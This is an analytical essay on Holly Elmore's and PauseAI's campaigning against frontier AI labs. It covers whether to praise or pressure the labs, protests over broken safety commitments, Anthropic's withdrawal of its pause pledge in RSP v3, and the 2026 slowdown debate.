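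In her 2023 essay, Elmore partly concedes the case for praising labs' safety policies. She wrote that AI companies then had little reason to agree to voluntary changes, but that campaigns for such changes would work much better if a pledge improved a company's image with a sceptical public. For that to happen, someone the public trusts has to say that the pledge is an improvement.

Animal advocates often divide cooperation and pressure between groups. *Corporate campaigns work*, a forum post that draws lessons for AI safety, describes "good cop" organisations that cooperate with food companies and "bad cop" organisations that pressure them. The good cops don't necessarily have to praise a company, because campaigners can reward it by ending a protest and moving on to its competitor. Elmore could reward a lab the same way without praising it as responsible.

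A former Humane League campaigner was less sure that these methods would transfer to AI. Pressure may work only when a campaign can hurt a company more than giving in would. A food company can change its egg supplier and stay in business, but a frontier lab that stops scaling may lose its position in the industry. Neither praise nor protest is likely to matter that much to a lab, but they could still be enough to win easier changes, such as better security or outside audits.

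Some forms of praise are less open to Elmore's objection than others. An advocate might say that Anthropic's policy is better than a competitor's but that neither company should be training larger models. This doesn't present scaling as acceptable, but it still identifies Anthropic as the better place to work, and Elmore's complaint is largely about talented people going there because they think it is the good lab. A ranking could therefore improve the labs' policies and also help the top-ranked lab grow.

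Conditional praise avoids more of the problem. An advocate could praise one measure, such as an audit, and say in advance that they will withdraw the praise if the lab drops the measure. Elmore's evidence against this is that Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after it dropped the commitments he had defended to her. But he never promised to leave if that happened, so we can't infer from his case how people would behave after publicly setting such a condition.

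### The cost of harsh criticism

Other people share much of Elmore's view of the labs but object to how she expresses it. Chris Leong, replying to her posts in June 2025, agreed that many people in AI governance lacked courage but doubted that her comments would change this. He wrote that shouting at people can sometimes make sense, but that it usually works better when they have a clear and realistic path to follow. Without one, he argued, it tends to cause conflict and achieve very little.

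Shapira supports PauseAI US and thinks Elmore often says true things that nobody else will. He didn't mind her telling people that it is wrong to join an AI company, but he objected when she guessed publicly at their insecurities or hidden motives, because she might be wrong and couldn't prove that she was right. He also thought these guesses gave people a reason to ignore the moral argument.

"The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on," Elmore answered. In her experience, when she politely asks people whether they have considered the harm, they give her a long, practised justification. She would rather make them uncomfortable enough to examine their own reasons. But she admitted that she often writes with more anger than she needs to, and that she doesn't calculate the effect of everything she posts.

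Elmore's 2025 farewell post to effective altruists drew immediate objections from donors. She had told the whole community that it should be ashamed of its complicity and that she was writing it off. One reader replied that they had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of things she had written, and that it was a mistake to write off people like them. Another donor agreed that some effective altruists were making the danger worse but said it was unfair to blame all of them.

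Someone else quoted a survey of users of the Effective Altruism Forum:

| Preferred policy on advanced AI | Share of users surveyed |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe US lab | 5% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents wanted an immediate pause or a permanent ban, and only 5 percent wanted to speed up. Another reader pointed out that Elmore was mainly criticising people who feared the labs but stayed friendly with them. The survey doesn't measure how many respondents fit that description, but it does suggest that the people she was dismissing included many who agreed with her about policy, whose support a small movement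 needs.

In 2023 Elmore argued that a campaign for a pause would make less drastic proposals look reasonable. She wrote that, in her experience, the existence of radical vegans could make it easier for more conventional animal advocates to get into institutions. Sociologists call this benefit to moderates the radical flank effect.

There is experimental evidence that a radical group can increase support for moderates in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group but different descriptions of a more radical one. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates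 as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

This gives Elmore less support than it seems to. PauseAI US makes a radical demand but pursues it through lawful protests and meetings with politicians, and Elmore firmly rejects violence. The experiments also didn't test what happens when radicals publicly shame the moderates. Moderates might look more reasonable to the public after being shamed, but be less willing to work with the people who shamed them.

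*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, another forum post, suggests that introducing a new position in the middle can make an existing one look extreme. This is an idea rather than an experimental result, but it fits one of the worries about RSPs. On a podcast in October 2023, Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's policy as a middle ground between building AI as fast as possible and pausing. He had some sympathy with the people who wanted a pause, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

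If the radical flank effect applies to AI, the moderates it helps may include the people who praise RSPs. That effect suited Elmore's strategy in 2023, when she wanted outside pressure to help people working on the inside. It is much less useful to her now that she thinks such praise helps the labs keep scaling.

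## The protests and what became of the pledges

Several of PauseAI's protests began with a promise that a company had changed or, in the protesters' view, broken.

### OpenAI's usage policy

Elmore planned the protest of 12 February 2024 as a general demonstration against OpenAI. While she was preparing it, the company deleted a line from its usage policy that had banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, and TIME reported that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The protest's "big ask" was still a pause, but Elmore made OpenAI's military work the "small ask", a topical demand meant to interest reporters. The protesters called on OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients.

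Dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees left work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore's group organised the event with No AGI, which opposed building human-level AI even if someone could make it safe. Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, later co-founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter. Both men had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to engage in civil disobedience, and Elmore told Fortune that she had "kicked them out".

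Elmore was already making part of her later case against responsible scaling policies (RSPs). She told VentureBeat that self-governance was not enough and asked what the point of such policies was "if they don't actually restrict OpenAI from doing anything they want".

Her press release contained a serious mistake. It said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. Elmore wrote that she had confused the two terms while drafting and was horrified when she noticed. She corrected the text, added a note about the error and told the protesters in their group chat.

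Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, accepted that this was an honest mistake but argued in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the corrected announcement still misled people. It did not mention that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools, was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, and still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. Samin said three participants he spoke to the next day were surprised to learn this. He had warned Elmore in January that readers might misunderstand the phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client.

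Some commenters objected to the word "deceptive" because it implies intent. Elmore replied to one of them that she hadn't expected people to assume the work involved combat or weapons. She said she and her proofreaders had probably been too close to the subject to see how a newcomer would read it.

Samin also pointed out that the usage policy covered only OpenAI's public services, so the company could always have signed a separate contract with the military. If so, the announcement wrongly presented the deleted line as one of OpenAI's "ethical and safety boundaries". But this also supports what Elmore told VentureBeat, because a rule that never applied to the company's own contracts did little to restrict it. Local News Matters reported that protesters returned to the headquarters in 2026 after OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of Defense.

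### Google's promises in Seoul

PauseAI's 2025 protest against Google DeepMind was about more precise promises. At the AI summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* says the company broke two of them. Commitment I was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Commitment VIII was to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment.

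Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. Three weeks later it published a short report that did not mention external testing, and then added a reference to external testers without naming them. When Fortune asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part, Google did not answer.

PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII. That distinction seems fair, because the wording PauseAI quotes from commitment I sets no deadline for publication, while commitment VIII calls for an explanation that Google would not give.

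On 30 June protesters held a mock trial outside DeepMind's London offices. PauseAI expected more than 100 people and called the protest its biggest yet. The message, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), was "Stick to your commitments." PauseAI wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser that the company would keep developing its testing and reporting (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*).

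In August, 60 British lawmakers made the same requests in an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which PauseAI UK published as *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google insisted that it had kept its commitments, but it also said that the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which answered one of the questions it had avoided in April. Reporters had been asking too, so the disclosure wasn't due to PauseAI alone, but Google's voluntary promise had given campaigners and lawmakers something specific to demand.

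PauseAI wanted to hold Google to account partly "to maintain the legitimacy of the international AI Safety Summits", where companies had made these promises. That aim is hard to reconcile with Elmore's worry that praising labs' safety policies gives them cover to keep racing.

Protesting mainly against broken promises is also risky, because a company can avoid such protests by promising less. Nolan noted that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. DeepMind was a natural target for a British campaign because it is based in London, but it was not clearly the worst offender.

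### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted about two years and five months. The company withdrew it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Those recommendations include security strong enough to stop most attempts by governments to steal a model.

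The new policy still contains some promises to delay, which concern "highly capable" models and depend on what competitors do. Anthropic defined these models as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
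| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors continue without strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

Elmore is most worried about the last situation, because that is what a race looks like.

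Other commitments apply regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic must at least maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It must publish safety goals, though it describes these as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. GovAI noted that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

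Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic now says it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

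Anthropic itself kept revising the policy, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it added that it might pause in other situations, and by July it had changed the wording to "would strongly consider" doing so, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But in July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised only that at least 200 employees would see them.

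### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safety, give regulators tested practices to build on, and help people agree about the risks. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

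Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation between many parts of the company. He believed this would not have happened without something very much like the RSP. His account is evidence against Elmore's view that the companies give too little in return for approval, although he worked on the policy himself.

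At the next level, though, people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Employees knew that finding a model too capable could badly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think they had judged unreasonably, but he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were below the threshold. Critics had warned in 2023 that a company judging itself would face this pressure. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic pause so that staff could describe the risk honestly, whereas Elmore would have someone outside the company make the judgment.

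Karnofsky also argued that a pause might not alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after further research, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that stopped alone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thought some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

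This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but it supports much of Elmore's case. Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies". If that was already true in 2023, supporters who told the public that Anthropic had committed to pause were crediting it with something it was unlikely to do.

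Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They wrote that if the problem was competition, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

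In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change but said it had broken promises that people had relied on.

### Did Anthropic drop its commitments twice?

Elmore told Shapira that it had. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists several changes that could count:

- In October 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against certain attacks, and allowed up to six months instead of three between full rounds of testing.
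- In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its level 3 security had to protect against.
- In February 2026 it gave up the promise to pause.

Elmore's count is right if she means the changes of March 2025 and February 2026, since both weakened the system of conditions that Hubinger had defended to her. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause only once, and it withdrew or loosened other commitments more than twice. Her broader point holds however the changes are counted, because nobody outside the company could stop them.

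### The marches of 2026

Four days after the new policy took effect, more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms of existing AI products, and other grassroots organisations. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

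On 21 March, protesters in San Francisco marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Landes, in *SF Protesters Call for AI Pause*, put their number at 200. The coalition included PauseAI, QuitGPT, Humans First and researchers such as Nate Soares and David Krueger. The protesters asked each chief executive to say whether the company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same.

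The marchers were asking for another conditional pause, a month after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise of one. Anthropic's promise had depended on its own tests of its models, while the marchers' version depended on an agreement between companies. This answered Karnofsky's main objection, because no company would have to stop alone.

But a chief executive could agree to it without giving up anything, since the promise would take effect only if every competitor also stopped. It could easily become the kind of statement that Elmore says gives a company cover. PauseAI had already cited one such statement approvingly. In its press release about the London march, it noted that Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, and it called on other chief executives to do the same. Eight months earlier, PauseAI had protested outside his offices, accusing his company of breaking its word.

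At OpenAI in 2024, Elmore used broken promises as evidence that companies cannot govern themselves, and she can defend doing so. But the marchers were asking for a new promise, and a company has little reason to make one if campaigners will give it no credit. PauseAI's protests therefore fit better with conditional praise than with a rule against ever praising the labs.

### Amodei's call to slow down

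In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The leaders of all three companies on the San Francisco protest route had now endorsed some kind of slowdown.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Karnofsky had warned in February that reaching a threshold like this would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Anthropic had since changed the threshold's definition, so the comparison isn't exact, and the company might have announced the result later if doing so had forced it to stop. Still, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before the promise might have applied.

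Anthropic then chose to slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

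The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The delay was not a pause in Elmore's sense, because it applied only to Anthropic, which decided for itself when to resume.

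It is unclear who persuaded Amodei. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The similar title and wording suggest that pressure from staff mattered, though the marches may have encouraged some employees to sign. If the employees influenced him, Elmore was too quick to say that influence from within doesn't work. But they would have done so by publicly asking the government to step in, which is closer to what she wants from people at the labs than praise for a company's own policy.
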